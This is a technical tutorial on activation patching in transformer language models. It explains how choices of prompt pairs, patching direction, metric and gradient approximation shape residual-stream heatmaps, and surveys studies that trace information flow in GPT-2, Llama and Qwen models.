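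The notebook then patches each head's attention pattern and value vectors separately. The attention pattern determines which positions a head reads from, and the value vectors determine what it reads there. For these four heads, patching the value vectors matters and patching the attention patterns does not, as one would expect of heads that carry information from the second subject. The giver's name is at the 11th token in both prompts, so the heads attend to the same position but read different information there. For the important heads in earlier and later layers, patching the attention patterns matters instead.

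Wang and colleagues had found the same four heads by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. The replacement outputs came from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated. They first identified the Name Mover Heads, which affect the logits directly. They then searched for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries, the vectors that determine where those heads attend from the final token. Patching heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 along this route greatly reduced the logit difference and increased the Name Movers' attention to the first subject. Because the four heads normally reduce that attention, Wang and colleagues call them S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for subject). The four heads direct an average of 0.51 of their attention from the final token to the second subject.

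This agrees with the map on the layers, the starting point and the destination. It also shows which heads are involved and how their output takes effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses the same timing.

That paper intervenes on the second mention of the subject after layer 6 and on the final token after layer 8, because at those points the relevant heads have written their output and no later head has read it. In the notebook's map, these are the second-subject cell in row 7 and the final-token cell in row 9, just before and just after the information moves between the two positions.

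### Testing the rival mechanism

The S-Inhibition Heads could still be moving either of the two signals that Wang and colleagues distinguish. The position signal indicates where the subject first occurred, and the token signal is the subject's name. Nanda's rival mechanism would need the token signal.

"Interpretability in the Wild" separates the position signal from the token signal by altering each sentence in different ways. Swapping the two names in the opening clause inverts the position signal but keeps the subject's name. Replacing the names with random ones keeps the positions but makes the token signal irrelevant. The paper then patches only the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads from the altered sentences into the original run and measures the logit difference.

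| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

If the heads moved only the name, the two columns would be the same. If they moved only the position, the three rows would be. Neither is the case, and a simple sum fits the results well:

$$LD \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,N$$

Here P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. N is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the inverted one. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference.

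Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name, and the rival mechanism explains only the smaller part of what the heads do. Nanda's corrupted prompt changes the giver from John to Mary, which inverts both signals at once and corresponds to the bottom right of the table. A residual map made from that pair alone can't separate the two signals, but other corruptions of the same sentence can.

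Wang and colleagues say they do not understand why the S-Inhibition Heads in their published circuit attend where they do. This matters when both names occur twice, for example when a sentence about Mary's day comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. A rule that removes every repeated name would leave no answer here. The average logit difference falls from 3.55 to 1.23 on such prompts, but the model still gives the right name the higher logit about 77% of the time. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) partly explains this by showing that heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10 still attend mostly to the second mention of the subject and less to the repeated indirect object.

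### Why one pair is weak evidence

Results from a single pair of prompts reflect both the mechanism under study and the peculiarities of the two names. "John" is a more common token than "Mary". Nanda found that a fixed bias just before the output raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", which is about a third of a typical logit difference of 3.

A constant bias of this kind cancels out of recovery because it is the same in the clean, corrupted and patched runs. It still distorts raw logit differences and shifts the recovery at which the model changes its answer. In the notebook's sentence about Dan and Sid, for example, the logit difference in favour of the right answer is 1.72 when the answer is Dan and 5.28 when it is Sid. A patch therefore has to reach a recovery of 5.28 / 7.00, or about 0.75, before Dan's logit exceeds Sid's when Dan is the clean answer, but only about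 0.25 for the reverse when Sid is.

Mirrored pairs, in which each prompt serves once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one, cancel the model's preferences for particular names. The notebook uses four pairs of names, or eight prompts. Their logit differences range from 1.72 to 5.77, but the clean average is 3.55 and the corrupted average is exactly its negative. A recovery of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an average logit difference of zero between the two names.

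As Nanda notes, a patch can score 0.5 without supplying any evidence for the right name, if it merely destroys the model's preference and brings the logit difference to 0. An intermediate score during the handoff could therefore mean that half of the information has arrived, or that the patch has disrupted the wrong answer.

Mirroring doesn't remove every confound. In all four of the notebook's pairs, the logit difference is larger when the answer is the second name in the opening clause. Four pairs are too few to establish an effect of name order. Mirrored prompts also can't separate such an effect from a preference for particular names, because both prompts in a pair have the same opening clause. Writing each sentence with the names in both orders would separate the two, and the templates of Wang and colleagues include both orders.

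More pairs also reduce noise from particular names and wordings, though this noise does not cancel as neatly as a constant bias. But averaging can hide differences between individual examples. Variengien, a co-author of the circuit paper, has said that the team always averaged over the full set of sentences and did not investigate those differences. The choice of sentences also matters. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small gets 79.7% of its indirect object prompts right, compared with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured on theirs. A map averaged over prompts that the model often fails could look quite different, so it helps to check accuracy first and to look at some individual maps alongside the average.

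### A checklist for reading a map

1. Check that the model gives the right answer on the clean prompts and the other answer on the corrupted ones.
2. Find every token at which the prompts differ, and mark the cells whose values the architecture fixes.
3. Check where in the layer the patch applies and whether the layer numbers start at 0 or 1.
4. Work out the recovery at which the model changes its answer.
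5. Follow the effect down the source column. The rows where it fades indicate which attention layers to examine.
6. Look for effects at tokens between the source and final positions, which would suggest an intermediate stop.
7. List everything that differs between the prompts, such as a name and its position. A strong cell could contain any of it.
8. Compare mirrored pairs, and check whether individual maps resemble the average.
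9. Patch individual heads and MLPs before naming a mechanism.

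## How the choice of prompts, direction and metric changes the map

The same model on the same task can give quite different heatmaps depending on which prompts the experimenter pairs, which run receives the copied vector, and which metric measures the change in the output. Most controlled comparisons of these choices involve patching attention heads and MLPs. Their results apply only partly to residual cells, because each cell holds the sum of many head and MLP outputs.

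### Which difference the prompts trace

Patching can only reveal what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give several examples based on the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes only the language, so patching locates where the model keeps track of the language. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" keeps both the landmark and the language, so patching traces which attribute of the landmark the model recalls.

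They also list corruptions of the indirect object sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table gives the names in order of appearance.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| John, Alice … John | Where the model represents the names |
| John, Mary … Mary | The name and the position of the indirect object |
| Mary, John … Mary | The name of the indirect object, but not its position |
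| John, Mary … Alice | Features specific to the task, such as the fact that a name repeats |
| Alice, Bob … Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

No row traces the indirect object's position separately from its name. To do this, Nanda suggests the order "Mary, John … John", which moves the indirect object but keeps its name. But the answer is then "Mary" in both prompts, so the clean and corrupted logit differences are nearly equal, and calculating recovery means dividing by a number close to zero. This experiment needs another metric, such as how strongly a Name Mover Head attends to the second name in the opening clause.

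Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of corrupted token matters. They patched the attention heads of GPT-2 Small one at a time on 500 sentences, and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. When they changed the second mention of the subject and used logit difference as the metric, they detected heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 as helpful. Of these, only 9.9 is a Name Mover Head. When they replaced both names in the opening clause, they detected exactly the three Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and none of the S-Inhibition Heads.

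On a residual map, the choice of which names differ between the prompts should affect the layers where the patching effect moves to the final position. If the second subject differs, the effect moves at layers 7 and 8, where the S-Inhibition Heads act. If the names in the opening clause differ, the effect should stay at those names until the Name Movers copy one of them to the final position in layers 9 and 10. Both maps would be correct, but they would track different information.

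Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploration, which narrow down what each location tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to use.

### Random noise instead of a second prompt

Meng and colleagues corrupted their prompts by adding Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one of the same length. They tested both methods on five kinds of task, using the same noise level as Meng and colleagues, three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings.

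| Task and model | What they patched | Gaussian noise | Token replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall, GPT-2 XL | MLP layers in groups of five | Clear peak near layer 16 | Much weaker peak |
| Addition and subtraction, GPT-J | Single MLP layers | Weaker concentration | Up to 4 times as concentrated |
| Multiplication, GPT-J | Single MLP layers | Nearly the same | Nearly the same |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | Attention heads | Some metrics rate a helpful head as harmful | No such error |
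| Greater-than, GPT-2 Small | Attention heads | Noisy, with little overlap | Mostly heads that earlier studies had found |
| Python docstrings, 4-layer model | Heads at each position | Noisy with most metrics | Fewer, clearer detections |

(In the greater-than task, the model completes a phrase such as "from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. In the docstring task, it supplies the next argument name in a function's documentation.)

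On the 145 pairs of factual prompts, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, depending on the number of layers restored together. In arithmetic, replacement gave the higher peak, so a higher peak is not a sign of the better method.

The indirect object task offers some evidence of what goes wrong under noise. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. Token replacement preserves this pattern with the names swapped. Noise splits the attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on the subject. Restoring what the S-Inhibition Heads read gives a recovery of 1.04 after token replacement but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise both removes the relevant information and disrupts the mechanism that would use it, though they call this evidence tentative.

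Noise also doesn't define a wrong answer, so one has to be chosen separately to compute the logit difference. The resulting map depends heavily on the noise level. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves little for a patch to restore. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever possible, and noise only when no suitable replacement exists or the prompts differ in length.

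### Restoring several layers at once

The peak near layer 16 came from restoring five adjacent MLP layers together, which is called sliding window patching. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone. Using noise for corruption and probability as the metric, as Meng and colleagues did, they found that windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums of the single-layer effects. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

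A window's effect could exceed the sum of the single-layer effects because the window keeps corrupted information from passing through the restored layers, which a single patch can't do. The layers may also carry out a step together that none of them can do alone. Either way, the score measures the effect of the whole window, not just its middle layer. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

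Patching a window of residual cells adds little over patching a single cell, because a clean cell already includes every earlier clean output at its position. At the source position, patching one cell makes all later cells there clean too, so only the first cell of a window matters. At the final position, no other token reads the stream, so only the last cell matters. A window can differ from patching its first or last cell alone only at positions in between, where it stops corrupted information from re-entering for a few layers while later tokens read from the position.

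### Copying clean into corrupted, or corrupted into clean

Denoising tests whether a clean vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a circuit of three components to show how much the results of the two tests can differ. In this circuit, A and B feed into C, and only C directly affects the output.

| Circuit | Denoise A or B alone | Denoise C | Noise A or B alone | Noise C |
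|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | No effect | Restores | Breaks | Breaks |
| C = A OR B | Restores | Restores | No effect | Breaks |

In the AND circuit, denoising A fails because B is still corrupted, so only noising finds all three components. In the OR circuit, noising A fails because the clean B is enough by itself, so only denoising finds all three. (Their paragraph on the OR circuit twice prints "denoising" where the argument requires "noising".)

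Another of their examples translates directly into a residual map. A toy two-layer model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 1 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 2 raises the logit of "Prize" if both words are present there. The corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Heimersheim and Nanda patch the components, but the same circuit also determines the result for each cell:

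| Cell | Recovery under denoising | Share of the effect lost under noising |
|---|---|---|
| Input, "Nobel" | 0 | 1 |
| Input, "Peace" | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1, "Nobel" | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1, "Peace" | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 2, "Nobel" | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 2, "Peace" | 1 | 1 |

The denoising map is blank in the input row, although the model needs both "Nobel" and "Peace". If the corrupted prompt changed only "Nobel", "Peace" would be the same in both runs, and patching the "Nobel" cell in that row would give a recovery of 1.

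For residual cells, the relation between the two directions is exact. Noising one cell leaves every other cell in its row clean, and denoising all the other cells in the corrupted run produces the same row. Since everything later depends only on that row, both patches give the same output. With R(S) for the recovery after denoising a set S of cells in one row:

$$\text{loss}(l,i) = 1 - R(\text{all cells in row } l \text{ except } i)$$

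A residual cell is necessary to the extent that the other positions at its layer are insufficient. If another position holds a usable copy of the information, corrupting the cell has little effect, however much the model normally relies on that cell. Sufficiency depends on what the two prompts share. A clean vector can be sufficient in "The Colosseum is in" only because "is in" already makes a location the likely continuation.

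Subtracting the recovery from the loss gives 1 − R(rest) − R({i}), which is the interaction between the cell and the rest of its row. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for model components, that noising and denoising estimate different quantities whose difference is the interaction. They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 Small by each measure and compared the rankings.

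| Task and corruption | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names exchanged | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The rankings agree less as the prompts become less similar. On the last task, the correlation falls to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. An individual head's effect can also depend heavily on the direction of patching. With unrelated names, Name Mover Head 9.9 has an effect of 2.575 under denoising but only 0.294 under noising. The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern, with almost no effect under denoising, because their clean output is of little use in a run where the later heads are processing three different names.

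If a set of prompts is mirrored, with each pair in both orders, the average denoising and noising maps are identical, although maps of individual pairs can still differ. This is because copying a vector from the "Mary" run into the "John" run counts as denoising in one order and noising in the other, but the patched run and its normalised score are the same. Running both directions is more informative on an asymmetric pair, such as one whose corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

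### Metrics and the apparent width of a handoff

The metric can make a gradual handoff look abrupt. If only two answers are plausible, the probability of the right one depends on the logit difference (LD) as follows:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-LD}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is −6 in the corrupted run and 6 in the clean run, and patching the final position raises it by 3 more at each successive layer. The table rescales each metric so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1.

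| Logit difference | Logit difference, rescaled | Probability, rescaled | Log probability, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four layers contribute equally, but when the change is measured by probability, the middle two account for 91% of it, so the handoff looks about half as wide as it is. Using log probability shifts most of the effect to the first two layers, because log probability can't rise above 0, the logarithm of a probability of 1, and has little room left to increase once the right answer is the most likely one.

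Heimersheim and Nanda show both distortions in GPT-2 medium, on a prompt that asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference appears as a jump in probability, and the log probability levels off after that. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and does not reflect the other changes. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because the residual stream is a sum, and each term adds to the logit difference approximately independently of the others. A component that adds 2 to one logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

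The metric also changes which token positions stand out. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of five MLP layers at every position of their factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With token replacement, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when measured by logit difference.

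Using probability as the metric can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one indirect object experiment, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03. The metric missed head 11.10, a harmful head whose measured effect was −0.022. The logit difference has no such floor, and it did detect the head.

Dividing by a small probability causes the opposite problem. A metric from an earlier study of arithmetic divides the gain by the right answer's probability in the corrupted run. Token replacement usually makes this probability tiny, and Zhang and Nanda found that dividing by it produced an extremely pronounced peak.

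### When a broken model scores 0.5

The logit difference has a weakness of its own: it rises when the right answer gains, but also when the wrong answer loses. This is why a patch that merely destroys the model's preference scores 0.5 on a mirrored pair, whose logit differences are x and −x:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{0 - (-x)}{x - (-x)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

When the baselines are unequal, a broken model scores exactly at the threshold where the model changes its answer. For the notebook's sentence about Dan and Sid, that threshold is a recovery of about 0.75 when Dan is the right answer, so a patch can produce a high number on the map just by damaging the model.

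Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits or log probabilities of the two answers separately. Log probabilities can also mislead, however. In Nanda's example, a model gives "Rome" a logit of 100 and every other token 0. Reducing the "Rome" logit to 0 greatly increases the log probability of "Paris", but it increases that of "Berlin" by the same amount. Nanda therefore suggests comparing "Paris" with "Berlin", a city that is wrong for both prompts. "Paris" should rise relative to "Berlin" if the patch supplied information about the Eiffel Tower, but the difference between them should stay about the same if the patch only disrupted the answer "Rome". This check is most useful for cells in the middle of a handoff, where scores near 0.5 are common.

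### Why gradients approximate whole cells poorly

Attribution patching, the gradient estimate, works badly for residual cells. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, the output of the first MLP was the only other poor case. The main reason is that a whole-cell patch replaces so much of the stream. If δ is the clean vector minus the corrupted one, the true effect of a patch is

$$\text{effect} = g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

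Here g is the gradient of the metric, and H is the metric's matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Doubling δ doubles that term but quadruples the first omitted term.

For a residual cell, δ is the sum of the differences in the embedding and in each attention and MLP output up to that layer. After ten layers, there are up to 21 differences, so the omitted quadratic term contains up to 441 products, including one for every pair of contributions that later layers combine. Patching only the tenth MLP's output involves one of those differences and one of those products.

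In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to the part of the network after the patch. The curvature of the whole later computation was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature made it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

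Nanda gives further reasons why large patches are difficult to approximate with a gradient. A gradient measures the effect of changing one quantity while everything else stays fixed, so it misses effects that require two changes together. For example, patching in a clean cell that contains both "Nobel" and "Peace" restores the answer, but a slight move towards either word may do nothing. The gradient is also nearly zero where an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, even if a full patch would change that weight a lot.

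Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each part of the model takes it as input, is another suspect. The final position after the last layer is a good test case, because patching there must give a recovery of 1. In a simplified version, normalisation only sets the length of the stream, so the gradient ignores any part of the patch that points along the corrupted vector. If the clean and corrupted vectors have equal length and an angle θ between them, and the logit differences are x and −x, the gradient gives

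$$\text{estimated recovery} = \frac{1 + \cos\theta}{2}$$

Two perpendicular vectors would give 0.5 instead of 1, while two with a cosine of 0.9 would give 0.95. This source of error is therefore serious only if the two streams point in quite different directions. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested the explanation by removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 Small and repeating both kinds of patching on the residual stream. The estimates did not improve, which suggests that other nonlinearities cause most of the error.

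Two recent methods make attribution patching more accurate. Zhang and Wang add the quadratic term, which takes one more backward pass, or split a large patch into several small steps and correct each one. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure a small sample of components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the rest. On a single prompt in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates exactly. These experiments patched heads, neurons and MLP outputs. Such corrections matter most when there are tens of thousands of components, while a residual map usually has few enough cells to patch each one exactly.

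### States that no prompt produces

Patching inserts a vector from one prompt into a run on another. For example, the input might contain "Colosseum" while one cell at layer 10 holds the vector for "Eiffel Tower". No ordinary prompt produces this combination, so the model might produce the expected answer through a mechanism it never normally uses.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions push internal vectors outside the range that natural inputs produce. Some of these changes are harmless because their direction has no effect on later layers. Others, which they call pernicious, activate hidden pathways or change behaviour that the experiment does not measure.

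One of their proofs shows how mixing natural states can create an unnatural one. Suppose all natural vectors of a certain kind lie within a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle.

Patching a residual cell copies the whole vector, so the cell remains natural. The row can still be unnatural, because it combines one position from the clean run with the others from the corrupted run. Later positions in a natural row usually contain information about earlier ones, so some of these combinations will match no natural row.

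Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether such patches succeed by causing abnormal activity in later MLP neurons. They recorded the range of each neuron's activation on natural prompts with the same answer, then repeated the successful patched runs with every neuron kept within its range. If the answer depended on abnormal activity, this should remove much of the model's preference for it.

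The experiment included whole-cell patches in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, at the subject token and the final token. The tasks were subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns and, in three of the models, indirect objects. In each of the 11 combinations of model and task, 0.0% of the successful whole-cell patches lost more than a typical preference when the neurons stayed in range.

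To find out what this check can detect, Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to the same models. These pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which patched answers depended on them. When a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, the check detected 80% to 94% of the answers that depended on it. When each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, it detected at most 2.6%. The check also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it could miss an abnormal route through attention. The result is good evidence against one form of the objection, but a mixed row is most likely to produce unusual combinations, which the check mostly misses.

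Trained interventions carry more risk. Liu and Chen also used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the stream to swap instead of copying the whole vector. When they trained it on the pronoun task in models with hidden pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. A whole-cell patch has no trained parameters, so it can't be optimised to use such pathways, though it may still activate one by accident.

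Grant and colleagues emphasise that how much an unnatural state matters also depends on the claim. If a patch changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the copied vector was sufficient to control the answer in that run, whatever route the effect took. To claim that the model normally uses the cell this way, we also need the later layers to process the mixed state as they would a natural one.

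## Following information from token to token: sweeps over many prompts

A row that mixes states from two prompts can show what information the patched cell holds. Suppose the prompts differ in both a number and a day of the week, and the cell holds only the number. The model should then combine the number from one prompt with the day from the other, so its answer shows which of the two the cell held. Several studies use such combinations, or ordinary recovery scores, to estimate the layers at which information moves between tokens, averaging over a few dozen to several thousand pairs of prompts.

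### Weekdays, months and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer open model from Meta, answers questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and similar ones about months and hours. For each kind of question, the researchers drew 4,096 random pairs from the prompts that the model answers correctly (71.4% of the weekday prompts, 65.3% of the month prompts and 70.8% of the hour prompts). They copied one whole residual cell at a time from a source prompt into a base prompt and counted how often the model gave the answer expected if one particular variable had changed.

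The table shows the possible answers when the source is "two days after Monday" and the base is "three days after Friday".

| What the patch carries over | Question the model then answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Three days after Friday | Monday |
| The number | Two days after Friday | Sunday |
| The day | Three days after Monday | Thursday |
| Both, or the finished answer | Two days after Monday | Wednesday |

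Each variable has its own map. On the weekday maps, the number is at the final token by layer 15, where 81% of patches change the number without changing the day. Patching the day works only at the day's own token and stops working between layers 15 and 17. The source prompt's full answer appears at the final token from about layer 18. The study infers that the number reaches the final token first, that an attention head in layer 18 then brings in the day, and that the model works out the answer there.

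The paper illustrates the number patch by copying from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday". Changing only the number and changing only the day both give Saturday, so this example can't show which one the patch changed. With random days and numbers, the two answers match in about one pair in seven, so a score of around 14% on either map is no better than chance.

### Why the day never appears alone at the final token

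Suppose the number has reached the final token by layer n and the day by layer d, with n smaller than d. Patching the final token at layer l then has one of three results:

- If l < n, the patch carries neither, and later attention layers bring in the base prompt's number and day.
- If n ≤ l < d, the patch carries the source number, and attention adds the base day.
- If l ≥ d, the patch carries both, and the model gives the source prompt's answer.

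A whole-cell patch copies everything that has reached the final token by that layer, so it could produce the source day with the base number only at a layer where the day had arrived and the number had not. No layer meets that condition. If the information arrived gradually, the boundaries between these ranges would blur, but a patch that carried the day would still carry the number.

Using pairs of prompts with the same number would help show when information about the day arrives, since any change in the answer would have to come from the day. These pairs still wouldn't show whether a patch had copied the day or the finished answer, because copying either one would produce the same output.

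The study separates the day from the number by replacing only part of the vector. For each variable, distributed alignment search finds eight directions in the 4,096-dimensional stream that carry it. Between the attention and the MLP of layer 18, swapping the day's directions changes only the day in 98.7% of held-out weekday pairs, and swapping the number's directions changes only the number in 98.5%. Just after the MLP, swapping the computed answer in the same way succeeds 98.3% of the time. Because the method trains its directions to produce the expected answer, this evidence is subject to the risk that Liu and Chen found in other trained swaps. However, the whole-cell maps identify the same layer.

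The combined answers also show where part of a computation happens, which an ordinary residual map can't show. After a patch at layer 15, the source number is present only at the final token, and no other position can read from there. When the model answers "Sunday" in the example above, it must therefore have combined the number with Friday at the final token, after layer 15. The maps support the study's conclusion that the model computes the answer at that token rather than copying it from an earlier one.

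These sweeps don't show what form the answer takes at layer 18. For "six months after August", the answer is February, but the researchers found that the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14. They copied the directions that hold the answer from month prompts into plain addition prompts such as "a+b=". At layer 18, this made the model output the sum (sometimes with 100 added) in over 60% of cases, and never a month. For prompts such as "twenty months after October", which the model gets wrong, 63% of patches still produced the right sum, so the error came later, when the model converted the sum to a month. On a whole-cell map, a vector containing 14 and a vector containing "February" would look the same, since both lead to "February".

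### Short-term and long-term goals

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* includes a full layer-by-position map for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 36-layer model. The model's task is to classify a goal as short-term or long-term. One prompt begins "The goal is to cook a warm dinner for the family", and its partner gives the goal of becoming a top chef instead, which changes the answer from "short" to "long". The map averages results over 160 such pairs. All the prompts have 34 tokens, and half the pairs list "long-term" first. The researchers patched the residual stream entering each layer and measured recovery by logit difference, using each prompt in a pair in turn as the clean one.

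| Tokens | Layers with a visible effect |
|---|---|
| The goal (positions 7–14) | 0–19 |
| The two options, "short-term or long-term" (positions 18–22) | 12–26 |
| The final token (position 33) | 20–35 |

At the final token, the average effect is indistinguishable from zero up to layer 19. By layer 27 it climbs to 84% when "short" is the clean answer and 80% when "long" is, then rises slowly. The study describes the sequence as reading the goal, reading the question, and then deciding at the end.

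The wiring guarantees an effect at the goal in the first row and at the final token after the last layer, but not at the options. Both prompts in a pair have identical option words, so any difference there must have come from the goal through attention. The timing also suggests that the final token gets much of its information from the options, because most of the rise in its effect comes after the goal tokens have lost their visible effect, when the options still have one. This inference could be wrong, because the goal spans several tokens, which could still matter together even if each has too small an effect to see. The map also doesn't show what the model does at the options, where it might store a description of the goal or already mark the option that fits.

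The study identifies layer 22 as the largest single contributor at the final token, with a step of 0.22 when "short" is clean and 0.14 when "long" is, but this contribution may come from layer 21. The patch replaces the stream entering a layer, so if the step is the increase from row 21 to row 22, it reflects what layer 21 added. Patches of attention outputs at the final token support this reading, because they single out layers 21, 24, 26 and 30 but not layer 22.

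The layer at which recovery reaches one half also depends on the metric. It is layer 24 for logit difference and layer 22 for the log probability of the right answer. For the log probability of the wrong answer, it is layer 25 if the right answer is "short" and layer 27 if it is "long".

Exchanging the clean and corrupted prompts turns denoising into noising, so the difference between the recovery curves for the two directions equals the interaction between the final cell and the rest of its row. This difference never exceeds 0.06 on average, so the final token and the other positions contribute almost additively during this handoff.

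The researchers kept the 160 of 200 pairs that the model answers correctly. Career and mastery goals make up 46% of these pairs, and words such as "top" and "master" appear more often in the long-term prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the map may partly reflect this vocabulary rather than the time horizon.

### Aligning prompts of different lengths

A separate experiment in the same study uses 71 pairs of longer prompts, in which the model chooses between rewards at different times. These are the prompts of unequal length whose positions the researchers matched by interpolating between fixed points, which include the option labels, rewards and times as well as the headings. If a segment between two of these points runs from token a to token b in one prompt and from a′ to b′ in the other, position p in the first corresponds to

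$$p' = a' + \frac{p-a}{b-a}\,(b'-a')$$

For example, if a segment covers tokens 10 to 14 in one prompt and 20 to 26 in the other, token 12 corresponds to token 23 because both are halfway through the segment. But the two tokens may play different roles, such as part of a number and a unit of time, so the method is better for comparing whole sections of a prompt than individual tokens.

The layer sweep in this experiment avoids most of the problem by patching the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice. Recovery rises steeply between layers 19 and 24, a range that overlaps with the one for classifying goals, and then levels off near 1. But the results of the two patching directions differ much more here, with noising having a larger effect than denoising in layers 20 to 23, by up to 0.39. The study calls this difference a "redundancy gap" and attributes it to redundant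 encoding, but a spare copy of the information elsewhere would make noising the weaker of the two. A positive gap means that the model needs this cell together with information at other positions.

### Answering one prompt's question about another prompt's text

Alignment isn't necessary at all if the patch covers only the final token. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, used such patches to swap questions between prompts. A typical prompt tells a short story and then asks for the city, the main character's name or the character's job. Suppose the first prompt asks for the city in a story set in Valencia, and the second asks for the name of a character called Bob in a story set in Paris. The researchers copied the final token's residual stream from the first run into the second and tracked three possible answers:

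- "Bob", if the patch changes nothing.
- "Valencia", if the patch carries over the first prompt's finished answer.
- "Paris", if the model answers the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story.

They call the third outcome request-patching. In Pythia-2.8b, a 32-layer open model, patches before layer 13 leave the answer unchanged, and patches after layer 27 mostly give the first prompt's answer. At layers 15 and 16, the model answers the first question about the second story as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. This accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15, on a scale where 0 means answering a random question about the story.

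Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They built 15 datasets from six domains: question answering, translation, factual recall, variable binding, pattern matching and type hints in code. For every layer, they averaged the results of 100 patches between randomly chosen prompts from the same dataset. They kept the 106 combinations of model and dataset in which the model was right more than 70% of the time. In 98 of these, the probability of the combined answer reached at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives to a correct answer.

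Request-patching also worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after. The patched vector therefore represents what the question asks for, wherever the question appears in the text. The clearest exception was an abstract pattern-matching task, where request-patching didn't seem to work in large models.

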